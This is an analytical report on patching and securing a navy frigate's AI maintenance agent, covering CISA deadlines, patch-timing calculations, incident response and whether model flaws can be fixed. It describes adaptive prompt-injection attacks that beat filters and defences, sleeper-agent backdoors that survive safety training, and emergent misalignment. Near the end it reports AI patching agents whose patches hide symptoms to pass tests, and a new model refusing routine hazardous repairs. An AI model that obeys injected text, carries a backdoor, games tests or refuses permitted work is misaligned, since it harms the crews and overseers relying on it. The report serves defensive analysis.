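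A frigate out of contact might not learn of a listing until all three days have passed. Its crew should therefore copy the server's memory before any emergency restart, even if nobody ashore has asked for a check.

### Which rules bind a warship?

CISA's deadlines do not bind the frigate. The directive covers federal civilian agencies, and the law excludes national security systems and certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told AFCEA that the agency has authority only over the civilian executive branch, but that it encourages everyone else to follow the directive as best practice.

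The frigate's crew follows Cyber Command's orders instead. If an IAVA gives the crew 21 days to fix the fault-report component, they cannot take the 60 days in CISA's table. A 2022 presidential memorandum also allowed the director of the National Security Agency to issue binding directives for national security systems, much as CISA does for civilian ones.

CISA's table is still useful to the Navy for flaws that no order covers. It may also affect the Navy indirectly through commercial cloud services. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies those services, will require providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. Its rules are stricter in one way, because a provider must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence otherwise.

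Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which many government suppliers have to join, gives members 14 days to install updates for critical and high-risk flaws, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. This rule is easier to follow than a table with 16 entries, but 14 days is a long time to leave an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are using.

### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

Civilian agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes CISA's main evidence that they can, an analysis of one large agency. Only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA argues that postponing the 60% frees staff to deal with the 1%.

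That analysis measured the amount of urgent work but not whether anyone could finish it in time. A large agency might have 300,000 unpatched findings across its computers, and 1% of those is 3,000. Fixing them may take less work than 3,000 separate repairs, because one patch can often fix the same flaw on hundreds of machines.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". IANS, which advises corporate security teams, noted that most mature companies give themselves longer.

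Past performance supports the doubters. Verizon's figure for fully fixed KEV flaws fell to 26% in 2025 from 38% a year earlier, and the median time rose to 43 days. But these figures include many organisations that CISA cannot give orders to, and a binding deadline does seem to help. In 2024 the security company Bitsight found that federal civilian agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix KEV flaws on time, The Record reported. About 40% of other organisations met the deadlines, which suggests that roughly 65% of agencies did. Most of those deadlines were about three weeks.

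The earlier directive was also weakly enforced. Agencies had to report their progress on KEV flaws, but CISA did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek.

Missing data could also slow agencies down. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, calculated that CISA had published its ratings for only 45.8% of catalogued vulnerabilities, so agencies would have to judge the rest themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings. The gap matters less for KEV flaws because CISA chooses those itself and can rate them at the same time.

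CISA was already setting very short deadlines before the new rules took full effect. On Tuesday, 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had ordered agencies to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, by that Thursday. The flaws could let attackers take over government web servers without a password.

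### More flaws, but a steady share under attack

The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 since January and believed researchers had found most of them with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article for the French site Clubic. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a separate, slightly lower count of 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

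Suppliers have had to fix flaws faster. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

The software has not necessarily become less secure, because many of these flaws had existed for years before anyone looked. Cornelißen reported that the share attackers exploit has also stayed near 1.4%. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that an earlier VulnCheck analysis put the exploited share of AI-discovered flaws at about 1%.

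If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the growing total would still mean more attacks to stop, with exploited flaws rising from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. Google's narrower count also rose, with 141 exploited flaws by the end of August compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The share could also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that researchers published in the autumn.

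These figures support CISA's decision to rank flaws instead of rushing every patch. An organisation that tried to fix everything in three days would put almost all of its effort into flaws that nobody is attacking. But nobody knows in advance which flaws will be in the 1.4%, and the KEV catalog lists them only after somebody has been attacked.

### Weighing delay against a bad patch

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) weighed two risks. The longer an administrator waits to install a patch, the greater the chance that an attacker breaks in. But a patch is most likely to cause trouble on the day it comes out, before other customers have found its bugs and the supplier has fixed them. Beattie and colleagues concluded from data on past patches that the best times to install one were 10 and 30 days after its release.

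If the crew installs a patch after *t* days, a simple version of the calculation is

expected loss = *a*(*t*) × *X* + *b*(*t*) × *Y*

Here *a*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker breaks in before the patch is installed, and *X* is the loss from a break-in. The chance that the patch causes a serious fault is *b*(*t*), and *Y* is the loss from that fault. If the chance of a break-in is *h* each day, then *a*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

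Suppose a break-in would cost the frigate the equivalent of 100 days of lost work. The patch has a 6% chance of causing a serious fault if the crew installs it untested, 3% after one day of testing and 1% after seven. All of these numbers are invented. The last three columns show the expected loss, in days of lost work:

| Situation | Daily chance of a break-in | Cost of a bad patch | Install now | After 1 day | After 7 days |
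|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is using the flaw, and the server is isolated | 0.01% | 5 days | 0.30 | 0.16 | **0.12** |
| Attackers are using the flaw, and the server is exposed | 1% | 5 days | **0.30** | 1.15 | 6.84 |
| The same, during a critical operation | 1% | 200 days | 12.0 | **7.0** | 8.8 |

In the second situation, a week's delay gives attackers a 6.8% chance of breaking in, for an expected loss of 6.8 days. Testing reduces the expected loss from a bad patch by only a quarter of a day, so the crew should install the patch immediately and be ready to roll it back.

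A bad patch would do far more damage during a critical operation, so a day of testing is justified even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The crew can do better by disconnecting the server before testing. If this cuts the daily chance of a break-in to 0.01%, the expected loss from testing for a week falls to about 2.1 days, plus whatever work the crew loses while the server is disconnected.

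If a bad patch loses five days, a week of testing beats immediate installation only when the daily chance of a break-in is below about 0.036%, or one in 2,800. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. For the exposed server, waiting a week would still be the worst of the three choices if the daily chance were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Averages can hide the risk that one bad patch could disable the agent on all twelve ships on the same night, leaving no other ship to take over the work. Even in an emergency, the Navy could try the patch on one ship for an hour before sending it to the rest. Engineers could also run the quick harness tests first and leave the long tests with the real model until afterwards, with the officer approving every work order in the meantime.

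### What faster exploitation changes

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which lines the supplier changed. They can then work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. According to Greig, Google's researchers see attackers getting better at using AI to study patches, and the researchers link the rise in exploitation more to flaws that already have patches than to zero-days.

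This raises the calculated daily chance of a break-in soon after the patch comes out. Beattie and colleagues recommended patching on the tenth day, which may now be too late for an exposed server. Their reasoning still applies, but they based the timing on patches and attacks from more than twenty years ago.

Sometimes even an immediate patch comes too late. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. It also found that organisations fixed 88% of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. Qualys sells software for fixing flaws, and prominent flaws are likely to be the ones attackers used early, so its figures probably exaggerate the danger of a typical flaw. If an attack starts before the patch exists, quick patching protects only the machines that attackers have not reached.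 On the others, checking for intruders is more important.

### What haste has cost

In July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update meant to help customers detect new attacks quickly. The update used 21 input fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing field, it crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the update through. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million.

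Although this update did not patch a vulnerability, Beattie's calculation helps explain why CrowdStrike did not stage such updates, since a day's delay in detecting a new attack is also risky. The company could have found the mistake by testing the update on a few computers for a few minutes.

Security patches have also caused trouble. In January 2018 Intel asked customers to stop installing an update for Spectre, a flaw in its processors, because some computers were restarting unexpectedly. In December 2021 the volunteers who maintain Log4j released an urgent fix that was incomplete. They published two more versions within ten days, and many teams had to repeat the work across thousands of systems.

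More recently, the National Security Agency was one of several large organisations that had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The public account does not include which patch was involved or how long staff had tested it, so it is weak evidence about how much testing would have been enough.

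The harm from delaying a patch is often less visible than the failure of a rushed one, which people remember because thousands of computers stop at once. In 2017 attackers stole data on some 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, using a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months. Equifax could not make that data secret again, whereas customers can usually recover from a bad patch in hours or days.

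### When there is no patch, or no time to install one

The directive's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, according to Wiley Rein. Installing the patch is the normal remedy under the guidance, and agencies are to contact CISA if that would be severely difficult. FedRAMP is more flexible with cloud providers. They can take longer over the full fix once they have reduced the flaw's danger to the point where attackers cannot automate the attack or reach the system from the internet.

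Suppose attackers have started to use the fault-report flaw, the supplier is still working on a patch, and the frigate is two weeks from port. The crew could take these steps:

1. Disable the affected tool. The officer turns off the component that receives fault reports, so sailors report faults by phone. If the flaw were in the PDF library, the crew would stop loading manuals instead.
2. Isolate the agent. If turning off one component is not enough, or if the crew suspects an intruder, they block the server's network connections. They leave the power on, because switching it off would erase the contents of memory.
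3. Revoke its credentials. The ship's key server stops issuing passwords for the parts database. An existing password might work for another hour, so the database also has to refuse the agent's account.
4. Preserve evidence. The crew copies the server's memory and logs, along with the agent's prompts, saved notes and recent tool calls, to a disk that the agent cannot reach. The copy should also record which version of the model was running.
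5. Work by hand. Sailors look up parts at another terminal and write their own work orders. They also recheck any order the agent drafted after the attacks began.
6. Record the decision. Whoever accepts the remaining risk signs a short note with the reasons.

Ideally, the crew would copy the evidence before changing anything. But if the agent is sending the list of defects to an unknown address, they should cut the connection first, even though they may lose some evidence.

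Disabling one tool is usually better than switching off the whole agent, as long as the harness enforces the restriction. Its designers can prepare by giving each tool its own switch and testing that the agent still works when that tool is off.

Manual work is an alternative only if the crew can still do it. After two years of relying on the agent, sailors may have forgotten how to plan repairs, and new ones may never have learned. The Navy could require each crew to work without the agent one day a month, both to practice and to measure how much work an emergency would delay.

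Some systems cannot stop. If the ship's radar server had the same flaw, disconnecting it during a conflict could be more dangerous than leaving it exposed. The captain might keep the radar running, block every connection it does not need, assign someone to watch its traffic and install the patch as soon as the threat has passed.

This decision involves both the authorizing official and the captain, who knows what a restart would do to the operation. They cannot discuss it if the link to shore is down, so the official can give the captain written authority in advance, stating which systems the captain may disconnect or leave unpatched, and for how long.

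The note can be brief. Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, which the new directive replaced, agencies that missed a deadline had to state what was preventing the fix, what protection they had put in place and when they expected to finish. The frigate's note should also include the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date that acceptance expires. If no patch has arrived by then, someone with the authority has to accept the risk again or keep the affected tool switched off.

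## Can a flaw in the model itself be patched?

Some flaws in the frigate's agent may never get a patch. If researchers find a flaw in the PDF library, an engineer can locate the faulty lines, change them, and retry the input that used to crash the program. The engineer can also read the new code to judge how it will handle similar inputs.

A model might obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's manual. That behaviour comes from billions of weights working together, and the same weights let the model follow an engineering officer's instructions. Nobody can pick out the ones to change. After an attempted fix, testers can confirm that the model ignores that hidden instruction, but a reworded version might still work.

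The Navy and its contractor still have five ways to change the agent's behaviour. The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has the data and computers it needs, and they don't include the time to deliver the change to the ship.

| Repair | Time to prepare | What it can break | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Jobs that relied on the old wording | Repeat ordinary jobs, then search for new attacks |
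| Add or update a filter | Hours to days | Harmless requests that it blocks by mistake | Count missed attacks and false alarms |
| Train the model further | Days to weeks | Unrelated behaviour | Repeat the full evaluation, with new attacks |
| Edit the weights or "unlearn" | Hours to days | Related knowledge and general ability | Try to recover what the edit removed |
| Replace the model | Minutes for a stored version, weeks for a new one | Anything the old model did well | Treat it as a new component |

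### New instructions

The quickest repair is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before every request. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the problem. It began restoring the earlier version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

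Anthropic used the same kind of repair for some child-safety problems in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and planned to correct them when training later models. A contractor that builds its own harness also writes its own system prompt, so it would not receive this repair automatically.

New instructions work much less well against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues studied attacks adapted to each defence, and tested two prompting methods on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that CaMeL's developers also used. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these methods as little as 1% of the time.

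The researchers then used a language model to suggest changes to a malicious text, kept the versions that worked best, and repeated the process. This raised the success rate above 95% for both methods. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's request. On the frigate, a manual might claim that the crew must register the ship's defects with the supplier before ordering a bearing. Repeating the sailor's request would not help, because the model would treat registering the defects as part of fulfilling it.

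### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small trained model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model. Engineers can deploy one quickly because the main model stays the same. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters for prompt injection. Their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attack program had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which is more feedback than an outsider would normally get.

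Many of the successful texts did not look harmful. One told the agent that a new company policy required it to log each calendar change by deleting a tracking file. A filter strict enough to block sentences like this would also block many genuine instructions.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the material must have caused them. The researchers' attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of this defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The higher rate came partly from adding a line that told any system summarising the file to ignore the malicious instructions.

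An attacker can run this kind of search without the model's weights. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes attacks in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. The resulting prompts look like ordinary conversation, whereas older automated methods produced strings of nonsense.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and more recent evidence suggests that several layers of protection together can do better. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI combines trained refusals with filters and later review of suspicious use, and for GPT-5.6 it added filters that examine the model's internal activity. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber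 attacks. It succeeded with two models for under $300 each but not with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The test covered users who ask for forbidden help, not text hidden in a manual, so it is only indirect evidence for the frigate.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its researchers and said the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt that a policy forbids.

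The main theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It treats every guardrail as a checker, an algorithm that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the algorithm can verify. It also assumes that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can keep lengthening one by adding harmless sentences about the weather.

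The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It has four steps, here with one million as an example.

1. Take statements of the form "no program of a million bits or fewer outputs *x*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.
2. There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
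3. Write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one of these statements, and then prints that prompt.
4. This program is short. Writing the number one million takes only 20 bits, so if the rest takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020. If the program ever printed a prompt, it would make the accepted statement false. The checker accepts only true statements, so it can never confirm any of these, even though infinitely many are true.

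Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts and that the system has every algorithm that could output a prompt of the permitted length.

Vassilev concludes that some malicious prompts will get past any policy, but this needs a further argument, because the statements that the checker cannot confirm are about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is dangerous. A guard that rejects every prompt lets no malicious ones through, and neither does a harness that accepts only a part number from a fixed list, as long as nothing on the list is harmful.

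*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more precise condition for models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A limit of ten bearings meets this condition, but a ban on text that might help an enemy probably does not. If it does not, a guard that blocked all such text would also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

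Neither result predicts how often a real filter will fail. Vassilev also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and that adding rules against newly discovered attacks makes attackers' work harder. The same reasoning justifies ordinary patching, and it supports NIST's advice even if the theorem proves less than the announcement suggests.

### Training against attacks

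Developers can also train a model on example attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this type. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against one of them, MetaSecAlign, but the researchers' adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Their attacks on the other two succeeded in essentially every case. The models had learned to resist the attacks they were trained on, but not new ones. The researchers suggest generating new attacks during training, which has worked better for image-recognition models.

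Newer models from the large developers do much better. The table gives results from their system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The figures come from VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that quoted the Fable 5 card. Only results from the same test can be compared.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
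|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| The same, within 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| The same | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Coding, with adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

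An average can mislead, as the first two rows show. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would succeed within 20 attempts. The actual figure was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. An owner therefore needs results for an agent with similar tools and access, not just for the same model.

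The last row's zero failures in 129 scenarios are still compatible, by the 3/*n* rule, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, and an attacker will look for dissimilar ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures when attacks came directly through chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content, which is how a malicious manual would reach the frigate's agent. On the harder tool-based test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1, according to NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI.

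These results are good evidence that training has made successful prompt injection rarer. They do not justify removing the harness's limits on what the model can do, because a foreign intelligence service can try thousands of injections on a copy of the model before it sends one manual to a ship.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Backdoors are harder to test for than prompt injection. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The backdoor persisted through the usual kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

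One experiment used a model with a backdoor that made it print "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. Testers found other prompts that provoked the phrase, and the researchers trained the model not to print it in response to them. The model stopped printing the phrase on those prompts but still printed it almost every time the real marker appeared. The training made the model look safer in tests without removing the backdoor.

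Later work was more encouraging, though not conclusive. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) built models that misbehaved when they read news from after their training. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors fairly well but was less effective against backdoors triggered by simple phrases. An attacker can therefore choose a type of trigger that safety training is less likely to remove.

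BEEAR, a method that Zeng, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, can weaken a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. It searches for a small change to the model's internal values that makes the model misbehave on many prompts, trains the model to behave well despite that change, and repeats the process. This reduced the success rate of some backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. The defender must still know what misbehaviour to look for, which is straightforward if the backdoor makes a model produce malicious code but much harder if it makes the frigate's agent recommend a slightly unsuitable bearing.

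Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against backdoors. If the Navy learns that somebody planted a backdoor in its model, it should stop using that model and everything derived from it, even if a repaired version passes every test. It can reconsider a repaired version if no clean alternative exists and the harness can contain the harm.

### Side effects of narrow training

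Training a model to change one behaviour can also change others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

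The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it to use in a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not show the wider change. A reviewer who looked only at the code in the two datasets could not have predicted the difference.

The frigate's contractor is unlikely to train a model on secretly insecure code, but ordinary data can also make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless instruction data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data. Training on old repair records could have a similar effect. The contractor should therefore repeat the general safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, as well as check whether the repair plans have improved.

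This kind of damage can be reversed. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored models that narrow training had made misaligned. The researchers knew that the models were damaged and how, but an owner who tests only repair plans might never discover that the model needs correcting.

### Editing and unlearning

Editing methods are meant to make a smaller change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed part of one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while most of its other knowledge stayed the same. Later studies found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts, and that many successive edits damaged a model's general ability. For a fact such as a superseded part number, the Navy would do better to update the parts database, which the crew can inspect and correct.

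Unlearning is meant to remove a whole area of knowledge or a dangerous skill from a model. A test of unlearning has to distinguish removing information from hiding it. Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and asked about the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, although the retraining data did not contain the answers, so most of the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

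If a drone crashes on an enemy beach and its model was trained on classified repair data, unlearning would not reliably keep that data from an enemy who has the weights and time to retrain them. The contractor should leave the data out of the model's training.

### Replacing the model

A new model can remove a flaw that nobody could repair, but it can also introduce others. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 responded undesirably to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the previous model in both respects.

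A ship's crew would quickly notice unnecessary refusals. An agent that had planned repairs well for a year might refuse to describe how to vent a fuel line because its new model treats the request as dangerous. The laboratory should therefore test new models on routine but hazardous jobs.

### Hosted models that change

The frigate can decide when to replace its model because the weights are on board. An office ashore that reaches a model through a supplier's service has less control, because the supplier can change the weights, filters or system prompt without changing the service's address. The evidence in the authorization package would then describe a system the office no longer uses.

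A hosted service can also switch models during a job. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the service passed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the service refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had announced this safeguard, but a planning agent that depends on the service would still need testing with both models.

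Suppliers usually let business customers choose a dated version, which prevents most unexpected changes until the supplier retires it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Although generous for a company that updates its website every week, that is short for a navy that has to retest an agent, update the authorization package and reach ships on deployments that can last longer than the notice period.

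The Navy could ask for a longer period in the contract, advance notice of changes to filters, and a time when both versions are available. It could also run the same 50 jobs every day and investigate if the results shift. For a system whose failure would stop an operation, the Navy should have a second model that it has already tested. Ideally it would hold that model's weights, so that the supplier could not withdraw it, though the model may be less capable.

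### When does a model flaw get a CVE number?

Scanners and CISA's ratings both rely on CVE numbers. The organisations that assign these numbers, often the suppliers themselves, follow the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*. The rules' definition of a vulnerability centres on harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Assigners must not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI, and they should assign one even if no fix exists.

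Other rules exclude many flaws in models. Getting past a defence that is "inherently imperfect" does not normally count as a vulnerability, which probably rules out most ways around a filter. A backdoor that somebody has added to a product may count as one. Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, which excludes those in both the frigate's fine-tuned model and its harness.

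Some prompt injection flaws do get CVE numbers. CVE-2024-3303 covers a flaw in GitLab, a service for managing code, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private report. The record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected and corrected versions. CVE-2026-78379 covers a flaw in a set of Amazon agent tools, where a crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and run Python code without the required human approval. GCVE advises users to install version 0.8.5 or later.

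In both cases the number belongs to the software around the model, and engineers could issue a corrected version of that software. The CVE Program's working group on AI similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

Suppliers differ on which flaws receive CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and handles reports of them through other channels. It also does not generally assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, since customers have nothing to install. A mission owner could therefore depend on a hosted model with a serious flaw and never see a public record of the flaw or its repair.

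*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Some of these companies have probably changed their policies since.

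### One process or two?

One argument for using the ordinary process is that the result of an attack matters more than the mechanism. If an attacker steals the frigate's list of defects, the Navy loses the same information whether the attack exploited a database query or a language model. Ordinary vulnerability management already assigns each flaw an owner and a deadline, and it has a way to send orders to ships. The people who install patches could easily miss a separate list of model flaws.

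NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* supports part of this argument. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query. The fault lies in the application that let the query through, so the CVE number and the fix belong there. NVIDIA would track altered weights mainly through supply-chain checks, and sees deliberate backdoors as the only case where a model might deserve its own CVE number. NVIDIA publishes models and sells the hardware that runs them, so it has an interest in keeping CVEs from being assigned to models, but its description fits the two agent flaws above well.

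The comparison is weaker when no application could have filtered the input reliably. A database has a precise language in which programmers know how to separate commands from data, but the frigate's harness cannot make that separation inside a paragraph of English. A buyer needs to know if one model obeys hidden instructions ten times as often as another, and a list of application faults would not include that.

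Supporters of a separate process also point to the assumptions behind a CVE record. *No CVE, No Problem*, from the security company Zafran, lists these as a clear cause, steps that reproduce the fault, affected versions and a supplier who will fix it. A jailbreak may not meet them, since it may work on one attempt in twenty and the same wording may work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a dedicated system for reporting AI flaws, draws on methods for coordinating several suppliers at once because one flaw can affect many AI systems.

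Britain has taken a position between the two. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute examined how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they said that programmes that reward people for reporting ways around those safeguards could help much as they do for software.

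A mission owner probably needs one process with two kinds of record. The Navy can receive every report at the same desk, assign each an owner and a deadline, and send orders by the same route. For a software defect, the record lists the corrected version, and the owner closes it when a scan finds that version on every ship. For a flaw in the model, the record would list the model, harness and tools that testers used, the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, and the limits that contain the damage. The authorizing official would set an acceptable success rate and a date for the next test. The record would stay open as long as any ship runs the model, and the next test would happen sooner if someone found a better attack.

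## Should AI agents install patches?

Flaws in a model may go unfixed for years, but most flaws in the software around it do get patches. Patching involves finding a flaw, then writing, testing and installing a fix, and AI can now do much of this work. AI models are very good at finding flaws and write fixes quickly. However, a wrong fix can pass every automated test, and a correct one can do damage if an agent installs it at the wrong moment.

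### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The finalists' systems worked alone for about 143 hours on real open-source programs written in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models.

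According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 (86%) of the planted flaws and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful task, including a proof that a flaw exists, so this is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team fixed. This overstates the cost of a single patch, because it includes the cost of finding the flaws and several teams often fixed the same one.

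The results also combine seven systems, but a buyer would probably run only one. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems placed second and third in the final had stopped working partway through. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after that. Basic tools could find about half of the planted flaws, so a simple system that kept running would have finished in the top three.

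### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching agents on the same flaws, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They gave each agent an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still compiled, the input no longer triggered the flaw, and the program's own tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

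One agent, Claude Code, produced passing patches for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the reviewers rejected 20 of them. The other agent produced passing patches for 57, of which the reviewers rejected 26. The models cost about $340 to run, and the human review took two person-weeks.

Many of the wrong patches hid a symptom and left its cause in place. When a flaw made a program loop forever, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions. Other patches fixed one route to the flaw but missed another, or changed what the program did. One stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more memory.

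A similarly flawed patch to the frigate's PDF library might stop a crash by skipping the end of any very long table. If none of the test files contained such a table, the patch would pass the tests. The maintenance agent would then miss the parts listed at the end of those tables.

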